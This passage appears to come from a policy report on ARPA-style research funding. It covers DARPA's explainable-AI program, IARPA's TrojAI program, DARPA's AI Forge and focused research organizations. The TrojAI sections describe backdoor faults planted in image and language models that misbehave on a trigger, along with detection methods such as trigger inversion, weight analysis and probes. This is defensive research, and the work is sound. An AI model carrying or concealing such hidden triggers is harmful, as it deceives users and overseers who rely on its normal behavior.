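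HSARPA, the Department of Homeland Security's copy of DARPA, shows that having potential customers nearby isn't enough. It had some in its own department, including the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, but its first attempt still failed. Bonvillian says that the department never set it up properly and that many of its early staff, who had come from DARPA, left in frustration. Elliott says people involved blame the lack of a clear mission.

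ARPA-E has the opposite problem, with a mission written into law but no customer. Its start-ups patented more than similar firms but didn't clearly do better in the market, as Mowery's argument would lead us to expect. New energy hardware needs a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers from the start. ARPA-E has tried to make up for the missing buyer with a team that helps researchers reach the market, though a National Academies committee said in 2017 that this effort needed rethinking. Its SCALEUP program gives further money to earlier winners, and the 2026 committee wants Congress to triple that program's funding to $120 million a year.

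Mowery's claim therefore seems too strong, but a weaker version holds up. A program can produce inventions without a buyer, but they won't be used unless someone is willing to take them over. That needn't be a government. In the drug industry, established companies routinely buy start-ups whose drugs have done well in early trials. But government programs have the most to add in fields where private companies won't finish developing an invention, and willing adopters are hardest to find in those fields.

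### When is the form a good choice?

Azoulay and colleagues ask what makes a problem "ARPA-ble". Combining their answer with the rest of the record gives six conditions that a funder can check in any field:

- There is a measurable goal, with intermediate targets on the way to it. An ARPA-E program on batteries for the power grid required applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the industry later adopted that number as its own benchmark. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the form suits the BRAIN Initiative, a US effort to revolutionize understanding of the human brain, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain.
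- The technology exists in some early form and has a lot of room to improve. If it doesn't exist yet, a manager can't set sensible targets. If it is mature, companies can usually improve it themselves.
- Companies and ordinary grants are leaving the work undone, and the funder can explain why.
- The funder can hire a very good manager and then leave that person alone to choose teams, move money and stop projects. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that these powers work much better together than separately, though nobody has tested this.
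- Someone has both a reason and the money to take over the result. ARPA-E's experience suggests settling this before the program starts.
- The funder can afford to fail. At Reinhardt's rate, even ten programs would have only a 40% to 65% chance of producing at least one transformative result. Anyone planning a single program should make sure that its ordinary results, such as a dataset or a better instrument, would be worth the money.

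## What happened when ARPA-style agencies tried to make AI explainable and inspectable?

Measurable goals are hard to set when the aim is for people to understand something. DARPA had this problem with its Explainable AI (XAI) program, which paid research teams from 2017 to 2021 to build AI systems that could explain their decisions. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, chose a narrower question for its TrojAI program, which asked teams to tell whether a model contained a planted fault. The testers knew the answer for every model because they had planted the faults themselves.

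### Explaining AI to its users

DARPA began planning its Explainable AI (XAI) program in 2015. Neural networks had recently overtaken older kinds of AI at recognizing images, but they gave answers without the reasoning steps that older systems could often print. The agency spent a year surveying researchers, called for proposals in August 2016 and started work in May 2017. David Gunning, who created and managed the program, left at its midpoint in 2019, and Matt Turek took over.

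DARPA intended its explainable AI program to help people who have to act on an AI system's output. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the example of an intelligence analyst whose software recommends investigating some activity. The analyst needs to know why the software recommended this and when it tends to be wrong. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, usually want to examine a model's computations for themselves.

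Eleven teams worked on the explanations. Some modified neural networks to make their internal features easier to name. Some used models with a simpler structure, such as decision trees. Others treated a finished model as a black box, varied its inputs, and fitted a simpler model to the results. DARPA expected the most accurate methods to be the hardest to explain, but this trade-off turned out to be less strict than expected. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a technique from the University of California, Berkeley that compares the evidence behind a decision with the evidence in the model's training data. The technique raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%.

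A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Its literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), has a bibliography of about 60 pages. DARPA also wanted the team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the other teams' results. That proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive diagrams instead. DARPA therefore still could not evaluate an explanation without recruiting people to try it.

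### DARPA drops the common test

The original plan looked a lot like LAGR's. Each team would spend 18 months demonstrating its system on problems of its own choosing, then 30 months working on one of two common problems set by the Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator. One problem concerned data analysis and the other the control of autonomous machines.

DARPA soon gave up the common problems because its managers thought they would learn more from a wide variety of tasks. The teams explained systems that answered questions about photographs, recognized activities in cooking videos, played Atari games or flew simulated drones. The Naval Research Laboratory then scored the design of each team's user study, including its choice of participants, hypothesis and statistics. Those scores could be used to judge whether a study was sound, but not to compare the quality of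 the teams' explanations.

For the early studies, the laboratory gave the teams a template with four conditions. Participants did a task with an AI system that gave no explanations, with the same system giving full explanations, with partial explanations, or with a standard system that couldn't explain itself at all. Researchers could then measure five things:

- how good the explanation was by criteria fixed in advance
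- how satisfied users were with it
- how accurate their mental model was, meaning their beliefs about how the system works and what it will do next
- how well they did the task
- whether they trusted the system when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong

About 12,700 people took part in the program's experiments. Researchers guided 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 worked alone, many through online services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. This was an achievement in a field where, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, developers test very few of their systems on people.

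### What the user studies found

Users preferred decisions that came with explanations. This is the weakest of the findings Turek lists, because people seem to like explanations whether or not they are good. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with an assistant that taught chess concepts and concluded that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. A team judged on satisfaction could therefore succeed with false explanations.

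Task performance is a better measure, and explanations had mixed effects on it. Turek reports that they improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. But reading an explanation takes effort, which could make people do worse.

Another approach is to ask people to predict what the AI will do. In a study with GE Healthcare, a Rutgers University team showed radiologists examples of how an algorithm had classified earlier scans for a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition, so they had apparently learned something about the algorithm, including its mistakes.

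Oregon State University's team had less success. It asked 124 people to predict a game-playing AI's next move at 14 points. Some saw heat maps of what the AI was attending to, some the rewards it expected, some both, and some neither. The team found no evidence that any group's predictions improved during the session.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, most of them also at Oregon State, argue that the traditional ways of scoring such prediction tests can mislead. If the AI has two nearly equal moves and the user predicts the wrong one, a simple count gives that mistake the same weight as predicting a blunder. They tried a measure called Loss in Value on a study with 69 participants, to find out which users the explanations were serving badly.

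The company Charles River Analytics, working with researchers from Brown University and the University of Massachusetts, had the most instructive experience. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained an AI to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The AI played about as well as a person and seemed to make clever escapes. The researchers wanted explanations such as "it turned west because of the enemy, and would otherwise have gone straight on", so they changed one thing about the game at a time and watched what the AI did.

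The explanations made no sense. After much debugging, the team began to suspect the AI playing the game rather than the explanation software. They removed enemies, moved the AI's character, or marked parts of the board as already visited, and the score collapsed each time, even when the game was no harder. The AI had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy to explain. Druce and colleagues compare the AI to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so.

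This was a useful discovery, but a satisfaction survey would probably not have revealed it, because an explanation that mentioned the nearest enemy would have sounded reasonable.

The company's final study used the strategy game StarCraft II. The first version failed because the AI's behavior was too complicated to explain to a non-expert in about an hour. In a simpler version, players defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI that was good in some situations and bad in others. After seeing the explanations, players had a more accurate idea of when to rely on the AI and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. But they had carefully balanced the game so that understanding the AI would help players, so the result doesn't show that explanations usually help.

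### What reached large language models

XAI's timing was unlucky. Its call for proposals came a year before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the program ended a year before ChatGPT came out. A few teams worked with text, but most of the test problems involved images, video, games or robots.

DARPA collected the program's code, papers and lessons in a public XAI Toolkit. Its best-known package, XAITK-Saliency, draws heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced a model's decision. These maps are useful for checking an image classifier, but they are not much help to interpretability researchers studying what happens in a language model between the input and the answer.

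Some of the ideas lasted better. Raytheon BBN's team, which included MIT researchers, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that a system's output could include the presence of both as the reason it had recognized a bicycle. Interpretability researchers still try to name what they find inside a model, although they now mostly look for patterns across many neurons. Charles River's software located a concept inside a network and then ran experiments with the concept present or absent. Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" follows the same logic. David Bau, one of the MIT researchers who developed the neuron-matching method, went on to lead NDIF, the service for studying large open-weight models.

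The findings about users probably also apply to chatbots, which can produce fluent accounts of their own reasoning on request. If people are satisfied by explanations regardless of quality, their approval gives developers very weak evidence that such an account is true.

### TrojAI keeps the answers secret

IARPA's TrojAI program addressed a risk to organizations that obtain a model from someone else and can't inspect the data or the training process. Someone may have altered the model so that it works well in ordinary tests but misbehaves whenever a particular trigger appears in the input. IARPA wanted software that would detect such tampering quickly and accurately before anyone used the model.

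IARPA announced the program in February 2019, and work began in 2020. Four teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton, built the detectors. In 2022 IARPA extended the program so the teams could also try to remove the faults. The testers came from three research institutions and from NIST, which had also taken part in LAGR.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, counts 19,264 models in 27 datasets. About half of the models had planted faults. The rounds began in June 2020 with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, cybersecurity and finally language models of up to 9 billion parameters. More recent tests, such as AuditBench, also use models with planted behaviors.

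In a typical round, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set with the answers so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the test set on NIST's computers. A team submitted its detector as a self-contained package, NIST ran it on a machine with no internet connection, and the score appeared on a public leaderboard.

A team could submit again about every twelve hours. By making small changes and keeping whatever raised the score, it could gradually, even unintentionally, fit its detector to the hidden test models. The testers therefore kept a third set of models, the holdout, and checked whether detectors did worse on it. In the February 2021 round, several detectors did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, which is ordinary overfitting. But they did about equally well on the test and holdout sets, so repeated submission hadn't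 fitted them to the test set.

NIST also made teams submit their official entries in a standard form that let other people run the detector on a new model and retrain it. This was a burden, since research code often works only for the person who wrote it. But the standard form let the testers combine detectors from different teams, and these combinations beat those that used only one team's work.

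### Choosing a score

Each detector gave a probability that a model was faulty. At first TrojAI scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which for each model is:

loss = −ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer)

A lower log loss is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.69. But log loss penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Suppose a detector judges ten models with 99% confidence each time and gets nine right. Its average loss is 0.47. If it makes the same ten judgments with 90% confidence, the loss falls to 0.33, though it is no better at finding faults. Teams noticed this, limited how extreme their probabilities could be, and spent a lot of time adjusting them.

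TrojAI eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The new measure rewarded detection itself, although it doesn't set the suspicion score above which a buyer should reject a model.

Removing a fault needed another measure, because anyone can disable a fault by wrecking the whole model. The testers used one they called fidelity:

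fidelity = (fault's success rate before − after) ÷ success rate before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts a fault's success rate from 100% to 40% and the model's accuracy from 60% to 57%, the repair's fidelity is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The testers measured language models' accuracy with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

The best score on a leaderboard from the last language-model repair round was 0.52. An entry listed under the name of NIST's own example code scored 0.45, higher than four of the six others. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that removing a fault completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem.

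### How far to trust the good scores

Detection went much better, mostly because of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had plenty of clean and faulty examples to compare. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the suspected fault. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

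In the language-model round of April 2024, the top four teams scored a perfect 1.0. That round had only 12 test models, and its rules required every planted fault to work more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the same four detectors on 12 models they had left out because the faults worked less reliably. Scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, by contrast, weaker faults lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

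The way the testers planted a fault could also make it too easy to find. In that same language-model round, a faulty model given the first word of its trigger would often supply the rest. The testers' linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, had an average score of 0.998 or 0.865 depending on one detail of how the testers had trained the fault into the model. They report that sparse autoencoders showed promise but had difficulty isolating the faults without more supervision.

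Detectors that did well in one round often did badly in another. When the testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other rounds, one team's December 2020 entries did well on that round's models and poorly on those from the other two. Another team's entries became more general with each round, as IARPA had hoped. Moving from images to text still took substantial extra work.

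Some false alarms came from shortcuts that models had learned by accident. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and such a shortcut can look just like a planted fault. This made detection harder, but it also meant that the detectors could find flaws nobody had planted.

Large language models exposed the limits of the approach. The program published 1,000 training models for its first round in 2020 and 12 for its language-model round in April 2024. It had deliberately shrunk the training sets to encourage more general detectors, but good reference models also became harder to produce as they grew larger. Reese and colleagues describe the older detection methods as obsolete for today's largest models, which accept too many possible inputs to search.

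### What TrojAI left behind

The program's models, scores and test software are public, and NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* covers the datasets round by round. The testers also released about 28,000 surplus models. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* listing, some were extras and others had missed the standards for a round. Researchers elsewhere have used the datasets, though Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside participation.

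It is less clear who will take over the detectors. Reese, TrojAI's program manager, told AFCEA, a defense communications association, that some teams might start companies and that the program might lead to commercial antivirus software for AI models. These were hopes rather than commitments from a buyer. IARPA therefore more clearly ended up with a lasting testbed than with the easy-to-use product it had set out to build.

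### Four other DARPA programs

DARPA has run or started several related programs. They differ in how much they offer to outsiders.

| Program | Aim | Shared tool or test |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | Defend AI models against inputs designed to fool them | Left Armory, an open-source testbed for comparing attacks and defenses, and helped fund the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
| AI Quantified | Find mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do | Promises methods for predicting a model's abilities, with experiments to check the predictions |
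| SABER | Test the security of AI used on the battlefield | Promises a team of expert attackers, with tools and exercises for military systems |
| CLARA (2026) | Combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning, so that people can check the results | Requires open-source deliverables |

Of these, GARD's software is closest to what interpretability needs, because people outside the program can run it on their own models. SABER's tools may never become public, given their purpose. CLARA's rule is the easiest to copy. A funder that requires open-source release in the call for proposals doesn't have to persuade a company to release its code when the program ends.

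### Detection is easier to score than understanding

Because TrojAI used an agreed test, everyone could see when a detector did badly on another round's models, and the testers could look for the reason. XAI's results are much harder to compare. Charles River's explanations helped StarCraft players, while Oregon State's didn't visibly help people predict a different AI in a different game. The difference could come from the explanations, the games, the AI systems or the measures, and nobody can tell which without a common test problem.

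TrojAI had an easier question than DARPA did, with a yes-or-no answer that its testers controlled, so its example does not show that DARPA should simply have picked a numerical target. A detector can also get a perfect score without anybody learning how the model works. Weight analysis may correctly flag a model without showing its owner what the fault does. If a funder gave interpretability researchers the same target, they might well produce excellent detectors and very little interpretability.

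The two programs cooperated once. Carnegie Mellon University's XAI team built a tool that helped a person look for likely triggers in TrojAI's image models. According to Turek, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020, early in TrojAI.

A later experiment came closer to scoring an explanation directly. Members of TrojAI's test teams built FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger from a faulty image model and turns it into a recognizable picture with a short description. They entered it in a 2024 competition whose organizers had planted 16 faults in one model. A hundred people used the pictures to choose the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. FEUD had the second-best average among the competitors. With FEUD's pictures, 92% of people identified the trigger when it was a clownfish, but only 3% did when it was an apple.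 Such scores are more useful than reports of user satisfaction because developers can see from them exactly which explanation failed.

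## What is AI Forge, and how closely does it follow the DARPA model?

In June 2026 DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge, a program that pays university teams to work on interpretability and two related problems. The third partner is a center at NIST that tests commercial AI systems. AI Forge has a DARPA program manager, as XAI did, but a council chooses the teams, each project lasts a year, and the goals are questions without numerical targets. It therefore looks more like a large batch of DARPA's seedling studies than like LAGR.

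### From a policy idea to a call for proposals

In early 2025 the US government asked the public what a national AI plan should contain. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed an interpretability effort comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project. Defense and intelligence agencies would first specify the kinds of interpretability they needed. The government would then offer prizes, or promise in advance to buy any method that met the requirements.

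The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* that July. One sentence of the plan recommends a DARPA-led program on interpretability, AI control (keeping a system within the limits its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under deliberate attack). The sentence, which DARPA's *AI Forge* reproduces for applicants, names NSF and the NIST center as partners but gives no budget, deadline or target.

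The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a longer case for federal money. It starts with a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders won't adopt unreliable AI and Congress won't fund it. AI companies projected that reliably understanding their models' internals could take 5 to 10 years, while some forecasters expected human-level systems as early as 2027. The memo argues that the government would then have to use powerful systems that nobody understood, or hold back and lose ground to other countries.

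The memo gives three examples of what a better understanding of models might allow: correcting an outdated fact inside a model, making a model forget a secret it has memorized, and blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Engineers can already attempt the first two, but the edits tend to make the model worse at other things. If they knew how a model stores facts, they might be able to remove one with less damage. This is a plausible reason to want interpretability, but not much evidence that a federal program would produce it.

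The author recommends that the government fund interpretability as a strategic priority, that agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to find and repair weaknesses in high-stakes systems, and that agencies favor interpretable systems when they buy AI. This purchasing preference would create the kind of customer that ARPA-E lacks, but buyers would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the author admits is currently difficult. AI Forge provides the research money, but its published rules contain no promise to buy anything.

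DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of 15 challenges, five for each research area, which DARPA published on June 1. In the launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge argues that companies have the large models and the computers, universities do fundamental research and train students, and some risky research needs both.

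On the same day, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute, and it received nearly 130 responses. A response was at most eight pages, committed the university to nothing, and put it on DARPA's list of possible partners. The responses therefore mostly show that universities want to be considered for research money, and DARPA is being generous when it calls them proof of urgent nationwide demand.

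### The five interpretability challenges

The first challenge is closest to what interpretability researchers already do. DARPA wants methods that find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and let an operator predict how they will behave under stress. Anthropic's spider experiment is a small version of this. To do the same for any important decision by a large model, a team would need lists of features, software for editing activations, and test models with known mechanisms. This challenge is therefore the most likely to produce shared infrastructure.

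The second concerns systems that fail only after a long series of steps, when investigators can't see the model's internals. Suppose an AI purchasing assistant misreads a supplier's email on Monday and orders the wrong parts on Friday. An investigator might replay the week with the email changed and see whether the mistake disappears. A shared format for recording what such systems do, with software for replaying the records, would be useful to many people, but it wouldn't provide any information about activations.

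The third is automation. A person who spent one minute on each of Neuronpedia's 60 million or so entries would need about 500 working years. DARPA wants software that writes explanations for different kinds of user, handles images and sound as well as text, and keeps checking that the explanations are true. It warns that automation could otherwise produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives", which is the problem XAI had with user satisfaction. The explanation software would be shared tooling, and the checking would need a testbed.

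The fourth challenge deals with agents, AI systems that make plans, use tools and store memories as they work. An operator wants to know why the system took a whole sequence of actions, not just why the model chose one word. One of DARPA's suggestions is to collect behavioral "fingerprints" of common failures, which might also help trace a failure to a particular part of the training. These fingerprints could be shared in a public library.

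The fifth is about how to check the scientific work of AI systems that know more than human experts, and it has little to do with interpretability. Projects here might produce public test problems, or ways of measuring whether an AI judge is reliable.

DARPA says it will measure success partly by "shared tools, common standards, and credible, verifiable benchmarks". Yet none of the five interpretability challenges requires a team to build a dictionary, a testbed or a hosted service. A team could respond to the first challenge with an excellent paper about one model without producing anything that other researchers could use.

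DARPA revises the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page from the company that runs the program's website, lists nine challenges for the second round. Only two fall under interpretability: predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. The question about scientific work has moved to a new research area called AI Assurance, and automated explanation no longer has its own challenge. The two interpretability challenges suit a military operator who needs warning of trouble, but teams could make progress on both by watching a system's behavior, so DARPA may end up funding less work on what happens inside models.

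### The rules of the first round

Only US universities and military academies could lead a project. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each could submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. A project would last 12 months and could cost up to $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. The lead researcher had to be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project.

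Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the process. It passes the abstracts to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a pitch day and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. At the end of the year, the teams demonstrate their results to the Council.

Teams use AI models and computing power through the cloud, and applicants leave the cost out of their main budget. This could help a university laboratory a great deal, depending on the kind of access teams get. Customers of a closed model normally send it text and get text back, which would be enough to study long-run failures but not to read activations. Unless a company agrees to reveal more, a team studying internal mechanisms would have to run an open-weight model on rented processors. It is also unclear which companies will help. Eight attended the workshop, but the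 website lists only government bodies and universities as participants.

The rules on ownership are better suited to shared tools. Teams should release their work under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request for information, told universities that couldn't accept shared intellectual property not to respond. These rules settle the release terms before anyone builds anything, but they don't fund maintenance of the software after the twelfth month.

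GovSignals' *AI Forge* confirms that the first round has closed, but DARPA does not appear to have named any winners as of early December 2026. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. For now, we can compare only AI Forge's design with that of a classic DARPA program such as LAGR.

| Feature | Classic program | AI Forge, first round |
|---|---|---|
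| Who picks the teams | The program manager, with the director's approval | A Governing Council |
| Who can lead a team | Universities, companies and laboratories | US universities and military academies |
| Length | Three to five years, usually in phases | 12 months |
| Goal | Numerical targets | Driving questions |
| Teams per problem | Often several rivals | Several awards a year, across 15 challenges |
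| Final exam | Tests against the targets | A demonstration to the Council |
| Open-source release | Depends on the program | Expected of every team |

### A council chooses the teams

AI Forge's Governing Council makes the final selection, whereas DARPA's usual tech council questions a manager but can't overrule them. DARPA describes the wider forum as a group of industry, university and government participants who will identify, fund and manage the research together.

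The best reason for this arrangement is that it may help move tools from research into use. TrojAI ended without a committed user for its detectors. If the agencies and companies that might use a tool help choose it, they have a reason to follow its progress and may be more willing to adopt it. They also know things that a single manager may not, such as which failures are holding up a deployment or which methods a company has already tried and dropped. The Council will also continue after Marge's term ends.

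But a council, like any committee, is likely to be worse at backing strange ideas. Companies with a say in the selection might also prefer research that helps their products to research that exposes their products' faults. A council that meets occasionally can't connect separate research groups as Fuchs's silicon-germanium manager did, though Marge still could. The published process doesn't let the manager move money between teams midyear, but with such short projects there would be less to move.

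Each university can submit only one abstract, so it has to choose among its researchers' proposals before the Council sees any of them. Northeastern University, the home of NDIF, is on the list of participants. If its researchers have one good proposal on interpretability and another on defending models from attack, the university has to drop one. The limit does save work, since the Council can't receive more than about 130 abstracts. A five-page abstract also takes far less effort than a full DARPA proposal.

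Restricting the competition to universities is harder to defend for tools than for basic research, because many of the people who build and maintain interpretability tools work elsewhere. Neuronpedia's developers, for example, could join only as a university's subcontractors or consultants, with Riverside's approval. The national laboratories can't take part at all. The restriction still has some justification, since companies can already pay for their own studies and students trained on these projects will add to a small field.

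### One year is short for a tool

Even after two decades of inflation, AI Forge's annual funding is roughly in line with LAGR's, which was up to $1 million per team. The main difference is that AI Forge's funding ends sooner.

There is a good argument for stopping sooner. Large language models overtook both Elliott's text-analysis system and TrojAI's older detectors. One-year projects let DARPA drop an approach as soon as the field overtakes it, and try more approaches. The $24 million upper estimate for LAGR's eight teams would fund 16 such projects at the maximum price, not counting computing.

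But 16 projects spread across 15 challenges would mean about one team on each, so the program would lose the benefit of having several rivals work on the same problem. DARPA could avoid this by concentrating its awards on a few challenges, but the rules don't require it to.

A university team also has less than a full year for research. If it takes two months to hire a postdoc and spends the last two preparing its demonstration, eight months remain. DARPA has tried to shorten the wait before the project starts. It asked universities whether they had ever signed a comparable subcontract within 30 days of being selected, whereas Ranka allows three months for contracts.

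The bigger problem is that AI Forge's published process ends with the demonstration, even for a project that succeeds. By contrast, when another part of the agency, the Multi X Office, held its own pitch day for short research efforts in November 2026, DARPA's *Pitch Day* listed the creation of future DARPA programs among the goals. A university can apply to AI Forge again, since new rounds should open about every six months, but its idea has to fit the challenges current at that time. Under the current challenges, a team with a promising way to automate explanations would already have to present it as something else.

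Twelve months is a reasonable time to find out whether a method works, but it is too short for a service that other laboratories are supposed to rely on. They would have to adopt it knowing that its funding was about to end.

### Questions where LAGR had numbers

For its first interpretability challenge, DARPA asks how operators could "accurately predict, explain, and audit model behavior" in critical settings, but it doesn't specify how accurately or for which models. LAGR's teams, by contrast, knew they had to beat the baseline by 10% to stay in the program.

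DARPA may be right not to set a numerical target yet. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests developing standard measures of interpretability but calls the idea "potentially premature". A badly chosen target can also do harm, as TrojAI's teams found with their first scoring rule. Leaving the question open lets a team propose a better measure than DARPA could have written into the call.

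DARPA wants researchers to prove their methods on "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks", but it hasn't supplied any for interpretability. This will make the teams' demonstrations hard to compare. One team may explain a small model's arithmetic and another may trace why an agent deleted a file, and the Council will have to decide which deserves more money. XAI's managers had the same difficulty after they dropped the common test problems.

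The Institute for Progress proposal suggests basing numerical targets on what the agencies that expect to use a tool need it to do. For instance, an intelligence agency might require that an analyst using the tool find the planted fault in eight out of ten models within a day. NIST could prepare the models and keep the answers secret, since it helped test the TrojAI entries and its center is already a partner in AI Forge. This test would suit the teams studying internal mechanisms, and perhaps those automating explanations. It wouldn't help compare them with a team that uses an agent's records to reconstruct what went wrong over a week, which would need a separate test.

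## How does a focused research organization work, and what has the form produced?

A focused research organization (FRO) employs its own full-time team for several years, whereas AI Forge funds a university team for one. Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques proposed the form in a 2020 policy memo, with a budget of $20–100 million per organization over about five years. A year later, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research to launch FROs, mostly with philanthropic funding. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a 2022 Nature comment by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, proposed FROs for mid-scale projects that universities, venture capitalists and government laboratories don't take on.

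By 2025, when Marblestone and Gamick reviewed their first four years, the maximum budget had halved to $50 million. They don't explain the change, but they push teams to work out how lean they can be, and few philanthropists would give $100 million to an untested kind of organization. Convergent Research reports on its *About us* page that almost $400 million has been raised from more than 30 donors for almost a dozen FROs, an average of about $36 million each if there are eleven.

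### Finding a problem that fits

Scientists rarely come forward with a plan for an FRO, because they have experiments to run and papers to write, and a detailed plan is wasted effort unless somebody might fund it. Convergent therefore looks for candidates itself. Its staff question researchers, hold workshops and ask which missing capability is holding up work in several fields at once. They discard anything that a university, company or government laboratory could already do. Marblestone and Gamick guess that 100 to 200 problems would remain. At $20–50 million each, solving all of them would cost $2–10 billion.

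Their account implies six tests for a candidate project:

1. The work is mostly engineering, and it has an end. E11 Bio, an FRO that maps the wiring of brains, is building an imaging system to make such maps a hundred times cheaper. "Understand the brain" would fail this test because no team could tell when it had finished.
2. One team has to do the work together. If a project combines chemistry, hardware and software, and a change in one forces changes in the others, the people involved need a common manager. If separate groups could each build a piece, grants or an ARPA-style program would do.
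3. The result is a public good that nobody else has enough reason to build. A tool that could support a profitable company should probably be a company.
4. Somebody can check progress along the way. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute, an FRO that develops faster ways to measure proteins, can count how many samples it processes at once.
5. Users are ready for it. Convergent has learned that a proof of concept isn't enough, so each FRO also does a kind of product development and recruits a committee of experts to connect it with likely adopters.
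6. The team has a plan for the day its money runs out. Convergent asks from the start whether the tool will end up with a permanent foundation, a government body or a company.

Some of these conditions conflict. A tool with many eager users tends to attract companies, and once companies are building it, it no longer needs an FRO.

### Why DARPA's milestones didn't transfer

Many early FRO proposals copied DARPA and set quantitative goals years in advance. This worked badly because teams couldn't forecast which results would matter by the third or fourth year, and they learned most from failures. Convergent also tried start-up measures, such as revenue, user numbers and the next funding round, but these are poor indicators of whether a team is getting closer to a new research capability.

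Convergent now advises each FRO to set a clear long-term aim, which it calls a North Star, and several kinds of goals beneath it. Impact targets describe the change the FRO hopes to make in its field. Go/no-go points test the project's premise, and a team that fails one may close early. Intermediate milestones show whether the current approach is working or the team should switch to another. Quarterly objectives can be as routine as hiring a lab manager or rerunning a batch of samples. Teams revise their near-term goals several times a year.

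Suppose an FRO promises to halve the cost of a brain map within 18 months using one kind of microscope, and a better microscope comes out in month 12. Under a strict contract, the team would have to finish with the old microscope to earn its next payment, but Convergent's system lets it switch the same week and keep the hundredfold aim.

The danger is that a team allowed to rewrite its goals can always meet them. Convergent tries to prevent this by sitting on each FRO's board, dealing with its funders and holding it to the most important milestones. But Convergent also chose the project and needs successes to show its donors. LAGR's teams faced stricter evaluation because government testers scored their code.

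DARPA program managers can also revise a plan, as Elliott did when language models arrived. The main difference is that changing course is harder for them, because they have to renegotiate with outside contractors, while the head of an FRO can reassign the staff.

Some founders also found it hard to release a tool before it felt perfect, or to manage a growing team, so Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. Raising more money halfway through is also hard, so Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. Recruiting has gone better than skeptics expected, and former heads of academic departments have joined. FROs still struggle to compete with the largest technology companies for some highly paid jobs. An interpretability FRO would struggle more, because it would be competing with the AI companies for staff.

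### The record so far

Parallel Squared has the clearest number. According to Marblestone and Gamick, its methods raise the number of protein samples a laboratory can analyze in parallel nearly 30-fold. *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, a July 2026 Federation of American Scientists essay by Daniel Correa, lists a 27-fold cut in the cost of such analysis among the achievements of FROs. Even if both figures describe the same work, they are different claims, because a gain in throughput need not cut cost by the same factor. Suppose a sample costs $100 to analyze, including $60 for machine time. Running 27 samples at once cuts the machine time to about $2 per sample, but the other $40 remains, so the total falls to about $42, less than a 2.5-fold reduction.

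Correa's other examples are the largest map ever made of which drugs act on which biological targets, and a global atlas of ocean alkalinity enhancement, which gets seawater to absorb more carbon dioxide. E11 Bio's hundredfold saving is still a goal.

There is little independent evidence on FROs. Marblestone and Gamick run the organization they are reviewing, and Correa is arguing for more money for the model. Nobody appears to have compared FROs with similar projects funded in other ways, as Goldstein and colleagues did for ARPA-E's start-ups. Such a study would have little data, since there are only about a dozen FROs and none is much more than five years old. The founders' review doesn't name any FRO that failed. Since the founders look for difficult problems, either they have been lucky or the failures haven't come to light yet.

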